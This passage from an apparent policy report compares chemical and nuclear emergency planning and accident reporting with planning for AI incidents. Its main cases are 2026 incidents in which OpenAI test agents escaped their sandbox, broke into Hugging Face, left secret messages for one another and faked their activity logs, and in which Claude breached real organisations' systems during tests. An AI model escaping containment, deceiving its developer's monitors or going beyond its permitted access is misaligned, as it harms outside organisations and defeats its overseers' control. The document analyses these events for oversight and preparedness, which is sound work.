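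An external plan shortens that part of the delay by setting out what staff should do when they are unsure, as Severnside's does with its "if in doubt" rule. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have had no such rule on 27 June, and nobody outside the company could overrule them the way a fire commander could at Severnside. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Teams responding to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its new monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the outside reviewers did not test that claim.

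A public warning on 27 June would have done little good, since no one knew whom the agents might attack. The useful step then was to stop the test, which belongs in an internal emergency plan. After 11 July a warning would have helped Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not know it had one to give. The early signs still matter for an external plan because the time available to act depends on how early the danger is noticed. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agents had wide control within hours of the break-in.

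No single body received reports from both companies, so nobody could compare them. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, while OpenAI's alerts stayed with its own staff. A control room like the one that takes operators' calls at Severnside could have asked OpenAI several days earlier about the server name in Hugging Face's evidence, but only if Hugging Face had already noticed the name and passed it on.

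Nobody had prepared a list of contacts in advance, either. OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a worried customer, and Anthropic had to track down organisations it had never dealt with. There was also no equivalent of the all-clear. Each company decided for itself when its search was complete, and each later found more.

Several other steps were improvised. Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model with published weights, run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises others to have such a model ready beforehand, as the firefighters at Severnside have their packet of maps. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its own models for defence. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, the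 Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced guidance for other companies, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed. METR's visit to OpenAI was planned for two days but grew to six as the reviewers asked for more complete records.

Much of Anthropic's response was to change its rules for tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed, to tell the model which systems are off limits, and to run a monitor that ends the test if the model goes beyond those limits. The company has also built a tool that blocks escape attempts as they happen. These are all on-site measures, and they would not help an outside organisation find out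 that an agent had broken in.

### What limited the damage

Hugging Face limited the damage it suffered by detecting the intrusion and cancelling stolen credentials before it knew whose agents had taken them. It also helped that the agents were only trying to score well on a test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that other people download. An attacker with the same access and worse intentions could have harmed many Hugging Face users. Luck may also have limited the damage, since many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons the outside reviewers could not establish.

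Luck probably played a part in Anthropic's third incident too. The model had stopped on its own in the original run, but when staff re-ran the test from intermediate points, it usually continued the attack. The organisations might also have kept Claude out with ordinary precautions, since Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that it got in by basic means such as weak passwords.

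Anthropic says PyPI's security systems automatically removed the harmful package. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, links to a story in the newspaper Der Standard that credits a man from Vienna with stopping it. The newsletter also describes how an outsider identified the package as Anthropic's, apparently by early August and without the company's help. Of the three organisations Anthropic notified in July, only the security company is known to have owned one of the 15 systems that ran the package. Anthropic has not said whether the "affected parties" it had notified by September include the owners of the other 14.

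## Who counts as exposed

Anthropic had to work out afterwards whom its agents had harmed, and it may not have found everyone. Planners at chemical and nuclear sites identify who could be harmed before any accident. They draw a *planning zone*, the mapped area within which they prepare protective actions, and treat everybody inside it as exposed. An AI developer has no obvious area to map around itself, which is the main objection to using off-site planning as a model for AI.

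### How planners draw a zone

Planners choose an accident, estimate how its effects weaken with distance, decide how much harm is too much, and draw a line where the effects fall below that level. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a version that a company can calculate by hand. In one example from EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009), a company stores 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, in a tank in open country.

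For the worst case, the company must assume that the tank empties in ten minutes, at 1,000 pounds a minute, whatever the cause and however unlikely. It must also assume a light wind and stable air, because gas mixes slowly in those conditions and stays concentrated for longer. Once a cloud has thinned to the harm threshold, which is 0.09 milligrams per litre of air for ethylene oxide, EPA no longer considers serious injury from a short exposure likely.

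EPA has run a computer model of heavy gases and published the results, so the company only has to look up the distance for its release rate. These are some of the distances for 1,000 pounds a minute.

| Gas in the air (mg per litre) | Distance reached in open country | Distance reached in a built-up area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.1 miles | 0.7 miles |
| 0.25 | 2.2 miles | 1.5 miles |
| 0.1 | 3.6 miles | 2.5 miles |
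| 0.01 | 12 miles | 9.3 miles |

The closest value to 0.09 is 0.1, so the zone is a circle with a radius of 3.6 miles around the tank. In a real leak the wind would carry the gas one way and most people in the circle would never breathe it, but the zone covers every direction because nobody knows the wind direction beforehand. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau takes a similar view of the "persons likely to be affected" whom the Seveso directive protects. Before an accident the phrase has to cover every way the accident could go, but afterwards it means the people known to be affected, who may be far fewer.

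The line is less precise than it looks. EPA tried two other models on the same leak and got 2.2 and 2.7 miles. A circle with a 3.6-mile radius covers about 41 square miles and one with a 2.2-mile radius about 15, so the choice of model alone can change the area almost threefold. The distance also depends on the harm threshold. *Offsite Consequence Analysis Requirements & Modeling* (Hall and Johnson, 2020), a training presentation for Californian inspectors, lists a threshold for chlorine of 0.0087 milligrams per litre, about a tenth of the one for ethylene oxide. In EPA's tables, chlorine escaping at the same rate in open country doesn't fall to its threshold until 6.6 miles away.

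EPA regards any distance over about six to ten miles as a very coarse estimate, since there are almost no measurements from real accidents to check it against. It also urges communities to base emergency plans on more likely accidents instead of the worst case, because the weather assumed in the worst case is rare and seldom lasts. Someone therefore has to choose which accident the zone is for before using a model to calculate how big it should be.

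### Two zones around one reactor

An accident can reach people by more than one route. Each American nuclear power plant has two planning zones around it, a smaller one for the radioactive cloud and a larger one for contaminated food and water. Collins, Grimes and Galpin (1978) set out both zones in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency*, on behalf of a task force from EPA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. State officials had asked NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for. The task force worked from a range of accidents instead, because each could have different consequences.

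The zone for the cloud has a radius of about 10 miles. People there could receive radiation from the cloud, from material it leaves on the ground, and from the air they breathe. The harm threshold is a *Protective Action Guide*, a projected dose at which officials should act. According to the NRC, 10 miles was chosen because doses beyond that distance would stay below the threshold in the accidents a plant is designed to withstand and in most accidents that melt the reactor's core. Another reason is that in the worst core melts, immediately life-threatening doses would generally not occur outside the zone.

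The zone for food and water has a radius of about 50 miles, and its size depends mostly on milk. Collins and colleagues expected the authorities to start protecting milk once the projected dose to an infant's thyroid reached about 1.5 rem. Under the older limit of 10 rem, a radius of about 25 miles would have been enough. For the same accident, the zone would therefore cover about a quarter of the area if officials tolerated the higher dose.

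Different people also have to act in each zone. Near the plant, residents may have to leave, shelter or take potassium iodide, which stops the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Farther out, the early steps fall to dairies and to farmers, who can move their cows from pasture to stored feed. Federal regulations (eCFR) require protective actions for both zones.

In the most serious class of emergency, officials would usually evacuate everyone within two miles of the plant and people up to five miles downwind, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*. This area looks like a keyhole on a map. Everyone else in the smaller zone, which extends 10 miles, would probably be told to go indoors and follow the emergency broadcasts.

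Evacuations in real accidents have gone past these distances. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities evacuated about 135,000 people from within 18 miles of the plant. This led American regulators to re-examine their own zones, according to NRC's *Size of the Emergency Planning Zones*. In 2011 the United States urged its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles of the Fukushima plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, sees a disconnect between that advice and the rules for American plants. The criticism is fair, but the task force never claimed that harm would stop at 10 miles. It expected officials to improvise beyond that distance, using the same considerations as within it.

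The distances may soon vary more. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting all types of reactor have planning zones tailored to each plant's design (NRC 2026).

### The argument from a worldwide population

The objection to carrying this over to AI has three premises.

1. Off-site planning needs a population that the planners know in advance.
2. The population exposed to an AI system is everyone.
3. No authority can plan for everyone.

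If all three are true, off-site planning cannot work for AI. Each of them is partly right.

Planners have never known in advance who would be hurt. At Severnside they know who lives near the tanks, but which of those people are in danger depends on where the leak is and how the wind blows. The useful preparation is knowing who gives the orders, how to reach people, and what to tell them. One of the NRC's reasons for the 10-mile radius is that detailed planning inside the zone gives officials a base from which to expand the response if they have to.

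Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that governments cannot predict which AI crisis will come, so they should ask what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. To avoid favouring particular scenarios, they combine three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the event, which gives eight scenarios for each type of threat. One possible crisis is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Without a list of victims, planners who imagine this crisis can work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need.

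The Seveso duty to inform applies before any accident, so the authorities have to identify the residents at risk in advance in order to send them a booklet. The external emergency plan mostly does not depend on identifying people beforehand.

### Four cases

The claim that an AI system exposes everyone may mean that anyone could be harmed, or that everyone is in danger at once. Only the first is plausible for most systems, and it is also true of chlorine, which trains carry through many towns. Planners draw an emergency zone for a particular accident at a particular tank, not for chlorine in general. The fair comparison is therefore with particular AI accidents, and who is exposed differs a lot between them.

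Suppose that a thief copies the weights of a frontier model. The copying itself injures no one, and any later harm depends on what the thief does. Officials could ask companies with enough chips to run the model to look for it, but that would not help if the thief or a friendly government had the chips. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a system that resists human control leaves dormant copies on devices in many places, ready to restart. It would be nearly impossible to say who would eventually be harmed, or how. The Seveso directive has a similar gap for dangerous substances in transit.

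An agent running on rented servers in several countries is easier to trace, because someone provides the servers and normally bills for them. Those exposed are the companies hosting it, the organisations whose passwords it holds, and those running software it can break into. The list could be long and may change by the hour. OpenAI's staff got a useful part of such a list when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The larger obstacle is legal, because an authority that can order a cloud company in its own country to shut down a server cannot do so abroad. It would need help from the other government, perhaps under a treaty.

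If someone uses an AI model to help make a dangerous virus and releases it in a city, health officials can then begin to locate the people exposed, regardless of where the model is. The virus spreads from person to person, so officials can start with the first patients, trace their contacts and work out where they have been. Before the release, they know no more about where it will happen than they would with any other outbreak, and they plan for it nationally in the same way.

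If infected people travel before they feel ill, any boundary officials draw around the first cases is already out of date. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain had prepared for an influenza pandemic and failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

The people exposed to a power cut caused by an AI system are the easiest to map, because the electricity company knows which streets each part of its network supplies and can usually see which parts have failed. Distance matters little, since two neighbouring villages may be on different lines and only one may lose power. Some Seveso authorities already count people by the services they could lose. According to the Major Accident Hazards Bureau, the outer part of the Irish public information zone can include people whom the accident would not injure but who might lose electricity, telephones or road access.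 Households would experience the cut much like one caused by a storm, but engineers need to be sure that the AI system no longer has access before they reconnect anything. Gruetzemacher warns that officials who lift emergency measures before removing the threat will end up in the same situation again.

Mengesha and colleagues give some support to this ordering. Their trial ratings suggest that governments could meet part of a biological or cyber crisis with existing institutions, but are much less prepared for a loss of control. The evidence is weak because the team covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. Still, the result is consistent with the difficulty being greatest where the harm has no location.

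The same model may cause any of the four, but that does not show that everyone is exposed to each one. Its developer may not know which map to draw. Planners for a chemical site with several toxic substances have the same problem, and they prepare for several scenarios. The operator of a chemical site has a complete list of its substances, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model could do, so planners for AI will miss some scenarios. That is a good reason to prepare abilities that are useful in many scenarios.

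### Whether an authority can plan for everyone

No authority could prepare an individual response for every person in the world, and the nuclear planners did not do this even for the people within 50 miles of a reactor. The 50-mile zone has 25 times the area of the smaller one, and Collins and colleagues explicitly advised against massive programmes such as stockpiling protective equipment for the public or building special shelters and new medical facilities. The plan for food and water is affordable because contamination has to pass through farms and dairies before it reaches anyone's kitchen. By changing what they do, a few hundred people could protect a very large number of others without those others having to act.

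Some AI accidents have control points like these. For example, a service that issued a stolen password can cancel it, whoever runs a public software registry can remove a harmful package, and a cloud company can suspend an agent's account. In each case a small organisation can protect people it has never heard of.

The premise therefore holds only when the harm doesn't have to go through a few places that someone controls. Stolen weights running on a thief's own machines meet that condition, because the harm passes through nothing that an authority could close. The argument fails as a general objection to off-site planning for AI, but it still holds for stolen weights, which may be the most dangerous of the four.

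### Mapping exposure by dependence

The main reply to the objection is to map exposure by dependence instead of distance, meaning by who hosts a system, who connects to it and who relies on it. The method can follow the steps of the ethylene oxide example. The planners choose an accident, such as an agent escaping with its developer's passwords, and trace connections outward from the developer. Someone decides what level of access counts as dangerous, for instance the ability to read private data or to change software that others will run. The result is a list of organisations with contact details.

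For the attack on Hugging Face, the list would start with the company and the four other services where the agents used accounts. It would then include people with private data or access tokens on those services, followed by anyone who downloads models and datasets from Hugging Face. In July, Hugging Face's account holders needed to replace their tokens, but downloaders didn't need to do anything because the public files seemed untouched.

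This is closer to existing practice than it sounds. Collins and colleagues wanted emergency plans to include the plants that process milk from the 50-mile zone "regardless of their location", so a dairy 200 miles away would be included if it processed that milk.

Gruetzemacher lists what an out-of-control AI system would need to keep going: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Officials can use that list to work out whom to call to stop the system. They would need a separate map of the people who rely on the system, or on the same data centres and power lines, to see who would be harmed by stopping it. Stopping the system could do more harm than the system itself. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse, and he warns that people on life-support equipment could die as a result. At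 Severnside, the protective action is for residents to stay indoors for an afternoon. The response to an AI emergency could expose other people to harm, and most of them, unlike the victims of the original accident, can be identified years ahead.

The reply also changes whom to warn first. The siren at Severnside warns everyone because everyone can close a window. If only a few people can do anything useful, they should be warned first: the cloud company that can suspend the account, the service that can cancel the passwords, and the security staff who can search their records for an intruder. The public should be warned once there is something they can do.

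If OpenAI had drawn such a map in June, before the July incident, Hugging Face should have been on it, because OpenAI was a customer. A map would have worked less well in two of Anthropic's cases, where the agents reached organisations by accident or through an intermediary. In one, a company shared its name with a fictional target but had no connection to Anthropic or the test, so no list based on dependence would have included it. In the other, PyPI might well have been listed, but the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package would not, because anyone can install software from the registry without an account.

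Keeping the map accurate would be hard too. A developer knows its own customers but usually not its customers' customers, and companies often keep their suppliers confidential. If the developer publishes a model's weights, there is no customer list. Even the Severnside plan needs frequent updates, and businesses change software far more often than chemical companies move tanks. Organisations that look unconnected may also share a supplier, so one failure could reach them all.

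### People the dependence map leaves out

Some exposed people have no protective action to take. The users whose data Claude copied from a company's database can watch for fraud but cannot get the information back. A patient on a home ventilator without a battery can do little about a power cut, and a commuter who has already breathed in a virus cannot undo the exposure. A system that warns only the few who can act leaves these people out, and their safety depends on someone else taking the right action in time.

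Seveso law has a broader duty to inform, which covers everyone likely to be affected, and the Irish zone can even include people who are close enough to be worried. A dependence map that adopted this principle would need a second list, of everyone who could be harmed, whether or not they can protect themselves. The list would be useful mainly before an accident, because preparation can sometimes make protection possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. For example, potassium iodide protects the thyroid only if people take it at the right time, so they need to have it within reach. A battery would likewise protect the patient on the ventilator, but only if an authority or hospital knew about the patient and delivered it beforehand.

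The other gap is speed. Collins and colleagues estimated that a major release from a reactor could begin between half an hour and a day after the first failure, and the cloud would then take one to four hours to travel 10 miles. Officials can use those hours because they drew the zone years earlier. At Hugging Face the agents had wide control within hours. If planners began tracing connections only when the alarm sounded, the damage would be done before they had a list of who was exposed.

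For accidents of this kind, Gruetzemacher proposes a *circuit breaker*, an automatic cut-off installed in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices collapse. It works without anyone identifying the victims, but it also cuts off every customer who was never in danger, so its owner will be tempted to set it so that it rarely trips. He recommends circuit breakers only where no AI system is deliberately working against its operators. Where one is, he wants governments to escalate step by step, with verification and formal authorisation at each stage, but a fast attack may not leave enough time for this.

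Neither approach helps much with stolen weights on unknown machines, because officials have no list of people to call and no way to shut the machines down. The remaining option is to protect the things that a copy might attack, whoever depends on them. Gruetzemacher suggests giving power plants physical shut-off controls that only humans can operate, and fitting autonomous machines with hardware that makes them check for authorisation before they act.

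## Reporting an accident to the authorities

A duty to report requires a company that has had an accident to tell a public authority what happened. It is separate from responding to the accident and from warning the public. At Severnside, the operator's emergency call brings the fire service and residents go indoors when the sirens sound, within minutes. A report can arrive later and contain much more information. The authority uses it to check how the company is dealing with the accident, and other companies can learn from it.

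California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has had a reporting duty for AI developers since January 2026. In August a state official told lawmakers that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The European rules on chemical accidents use a different threshold, which covers many accidents that injure nobody.

### What Seveso operators and governments must report

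Article 16 of the European Union directive requires the operator to inform the competent authority "as soon as practicable" after a major accident. As information becomes available, the operator must describe the circumstances, the substances involved, the emergency measures it took, and any data for assessing the effects on people, property and the environment. It must also explain how it will limit the longer-term effects and prevent another accident. If an investigation finds new facts, the operator must correct its earlier account.

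Most of what Article 16 requires goes beyond simple notification, and the accident at Seveso shows why. ICMESA's managers reported a cloud of herbicide the next day, which might have satisfied a rule that required only notice, but they did not disclose the dioxin for at least three days after learning of it. Article 16 would have required them to name it as soon as they knew.

Article 17 then requires the authority to ensure that the necessary measures are taken, investigate the technical, organisational and managerial causes, make the operator put things right, and recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. The authority must also tell the people likely to be affected about the accident and, where relevant, the steps to reduce the harm.

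The national government sends the European Commission a second report within a year if the accident meets any one of the criteria in the sixth annex of the European Union directive. One death is enough, as is a hospital stay of at least 24 hours for one person outside the site or six people inside it. Property damage counts if it reaches €2 million inside the site or €500,000 outside it, so harm to neighbours carries more weight. An evacuation or an order to stay indoors counts if it lasts more than two hours and the number of people multiplied by the hours reaches 500, as when 200 people are kept indoors for three hours. Any effect in another country also counts, however small.

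Under one criterion, an accident can be reportable even if it causes no harm. A fire, explosion or accidental release qualifies if it involves at least 5 per cent of the quantity that puts a site in the upper tier. For ammonium nitrate fertiliser of normal commercial quality, that 5 per cent is 250 tonnes. The thirty tons that exploded at West were far below this threshold, so only the casualties and damage would have made that accident reportable.

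The annex also says that governments "should" notify the Commission of near misses (events that could foreseeably have caused a major accident but did not) if they are of particular technical interest. This is weaker than the "must" that applies to the other criteria, and each government decides which near misses are of interest.

Many of the events reported under these rules had no victims. The European Commission had published 87 events for 2019 to 2022: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one event of another kind. By its count, 21 involved deaths and 22 involved injuries, so at least 44 hurt nobody. Events were most often reported because of the quantity of the substance involved, and next most often for the lessons they offered. The Commission also states that there were 22 major accidents a year in this period, but that figure matches its counts only if near misses are included.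 Without them, the figure is about 16.

### What happens to the reports

The reports go into eMARS, a database that the Major Accident Hazards Bureau runs for the European Commission. Anyone can search it, but the Commission leaves out company and place names to avoid a culture of blame, which it believes would make authorities and operators less willing to give a full account. Reports often appear two or three years after the accident, or later if there is a court case. The bureau's parent body, the Joint Research Centre, also publishes case studies of the lessons from accidents.

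Hedlund and Andersen (2006), in *Institutional support of learning from accidents*, examined how useful the database was in practice. In 1994 a Danish company applied to store about 1,580 tonnes of methanol in a harbour tank that had previously held petrol. The company knew of no earlier accidents with methanol tanks. Hedlund, who was advising the county, asked for a search of the database. When he and Andersen repeated the search in 2006, they found only two relevant records. One, about a tank that exploded when lightning struck it, had nothing in the field for lessons learned.

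Even that limited record was useful, because it prompted Hedlund to compare methanol with petrol. Petrol vapour in a tank is normally too concentrated to burn, but methanol vapour can ignite whenever the liquid is between 6 and 35 °C, as it is most of the time in Europe. Neither the company nor the county had known this. In 2005 another Danish company applied to do the same thing in a different harbour. The officials there asked it to calculate the effects of leaks and fires, but apparently not of an explosion inside the tank.

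Hedlund and Andersen also found 16 relevant methanol accidents in a commercial database, compared with two in the official one. They suspect that the legal criteria leave out some serious accidents. In 2003 an explosion injured 20 workers and destroyed a production line for glyoxylic acid, which the directive did not cover. The accident may have been reportable only because listed substances such as methanol were also present. The same installation exploded again a year later, soon after reopening.

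The paper is twenty years old and examined only one substance closely, so it is weak evidence about the database today. But it shows that reporting can fail even when companies obey the law, because the definition can exclude a serious accident, or a lesson can be recorded in the database without reaching the next official who needs it.

### The reporting rules for AI

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. New York passed the RAISE Act in late 2025.

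| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso directive, operators | A major accident | As soon as practicable | The competent authority | The authority tells the people likely to be affected |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised summary once a year from January 2027 |
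| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | A state office | Annual reports by the office |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |

The Californian report can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer may file a correction later but does not have to. The law does not require the report to say whom the incident affected or what the company will do to prevent another, both of which Article 16 covers.

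The Office of Emergency Services must review each report. Unlike a Seveso authority, it has no duty under this part of the law to investigate or to tell the people affected. It may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summary combines and anonymises them.

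Members of the public can file reports too, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The largest developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, but the companies write them.

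The states differ most clearly in their deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72 hours with the tiered deadlines in California and the EU. Illinois passed its own law in mid-2026, which KPMG (2026) says is based on New York's and California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects that all three states cover. KPMG warns that some state AI laws may face a federal challenge. California has partly prepared for a federal rule by allowing its office to let developers report under a federal standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict.

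### Why the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view at a hearing on 10 August covered by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law's definition, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, has four parts, and an event needs to meet only one of them.

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody, so it does not matter what the agents could reach.

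2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has become real. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have acted in one of three listed ways. Two of them fit the attack well, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The harm was far too small, though. Intangible property counts, so stolen data could in principle qualify, but only if the loss passed a billion dollars.

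3. The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents by most ordinary meanings of the phrase, but again nobody was hurt.

4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

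The fourth part does not require an injury, and it is the part the attack comes closest to meeting. Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of OpenAI. The exclusion for evaluations may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI. News coverage has tended to treat the exclusion as decisive. For example, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

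The fourth part is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law gives no measure for this, and the developer is the first to judge it. One could argue that about 700 agents cooperating in an unplanned attack plainly raised the risk, or that agents trying to fool a test scorer were nowhere near killing 50 people. Snow's conclusion is therefore clearly right on the first three parts and debatable on the fourth.

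Anthropic's breaches are easier to classify. They also injured nobody, and Claude sometimes mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, so it was not obviously trying to deceive Anthropic. Mission Local adds that SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Meta or a case in May, reported by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers are encouraged to report incidents with smaller models but have no duty to do so, however capable those models are.

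### The European inquiries

The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm. Under the AI Act it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice gives developers who have signed it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so under the code's wording OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning of its models' role.

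It is disputed whether the rules applied at all. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law's scope. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

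That article could support either side. OpenAI was testing in what it believed was a sandbox, which is not real-world testing within the meaning of the Act. But the agents did act in the real world, and the exemption is presumably meant to protect research that affects nobody outside the laboratory. One of the models may also have been released already. KQED reports that OpenAI described them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol was already out. If the exemption covers the tests, a developer would have to report a breach by a released model but not the same breach by a stronger one that it was still testing.

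Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack, and that members of Congress have asked the company for key records with little success. These inquiries began after the companies or their victims had gone public. An authority that relied on such inquiries would miss the breaches that nobody chose to disclose.

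### Near misses and too many reports

The main criticism of harm-based triggers is that they leave out the events that would give the earliest warning. KQED points out that nobody in government can tell how often models have broken out at companies that chose not to disclose it. California requires a company that has been hacked to disclose a data breach, but a company whose AI did the hacking has no matching duty. This is partly why the first public warning in July came from Hugging Face.

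Outsiders also have no way to check compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She added that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. An office that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or whether developers decided that none had to be reported. Seveso inspectors, by contrast, can visit a site and read its records even if it has reported no accident.

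The opposing worry is that a wider definition would overwhelm the office with reports of minor events. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the sorting of incident reports among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A small team that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one, much as OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert of 27 June and let the test continue.

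The number of reports depends on which events must be reported. A rule could require a report whenever an AI agent gains access, without permission, to a system belonging to someone else. A company could establish this quickly, as it can the quantity of a chemical, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic found four such incidents in total when it searched its own records, a number any office could manage. A rule covering every attempt to leave a sandbox, successful or not, would produce far more reports, many of them false alarms.

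Experience with Seveso suggests that optional reporting of near misses produces too few reports. Governments contributed 24 in four years, from more than 11,000 sites. But a government has to select and write up each of these reports, whereas software could file AI reports automatically, so the European figure may be a poor guide to AI reporting.

### Changes proposed since August

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It also wants developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout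 a model's development.

This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where agents copied private code, and Anthropic's test in which Claude got into a customer database. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses. But the definition might not cover an agent that deleted records or shut down a service without reading anything confidential. It might also exclude the takeover of the shared server on 5 July, because the server belonged to OpenAI, not to a third party. That takeover was the best warning of the attack that followed, so a definition limited to third parties would leave out the report that would have been most useful to them.

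Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required yearly audits by outside firms, among other things, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that those audits could have led to measures that prevent such incidents. Wiener and Calvin both have a stake in the bill, and its effect is hard to judge, since a yearly audit could easily have missed something that developed over six weeks. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

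On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) presents the order as a response to the rogue AI incidents and a revival of parts of the vetoed bill. Lawmakers questioned company executives and experts at a committee hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In a November report, Singer and colleagues conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

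A wider definition would do little for the victims without a shorter deadline. If the alert of 27 June had been reportable, California's 15-day limit would have given OpenAI until 12 July, by which time the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started with the server takeover on 5 July, the deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June or 8 July, both before the first outside break-in. California's 24-hour rule would not have applied, because it covers only a risk of death or serious physical injury.

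Even from a report on 30 June, the office would have learned only that agents were scanning OpenAI's research network and leaving one another messages. To act on it, staff would have needed the authority to question the company and a procedure for deciding whether the test should stop.

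## Government emergency plans and response playbooks for AI

The Californian official who received a report about the alert of 27 June would have needed instructions on what to do next. A *playbook* gives those instructions for one type of incident, as a written sequence of steps with named roles. Governments have begun to write playbooks and emergency plans for AI, but those in force mostly cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, like a chemical company's internal plan. To protect everyone else, governments still rely on plans they wrote for hacking and natural disasters. Most plans for protecting the public from an AI accident are only proposals.

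### Ten practices for the laboratory

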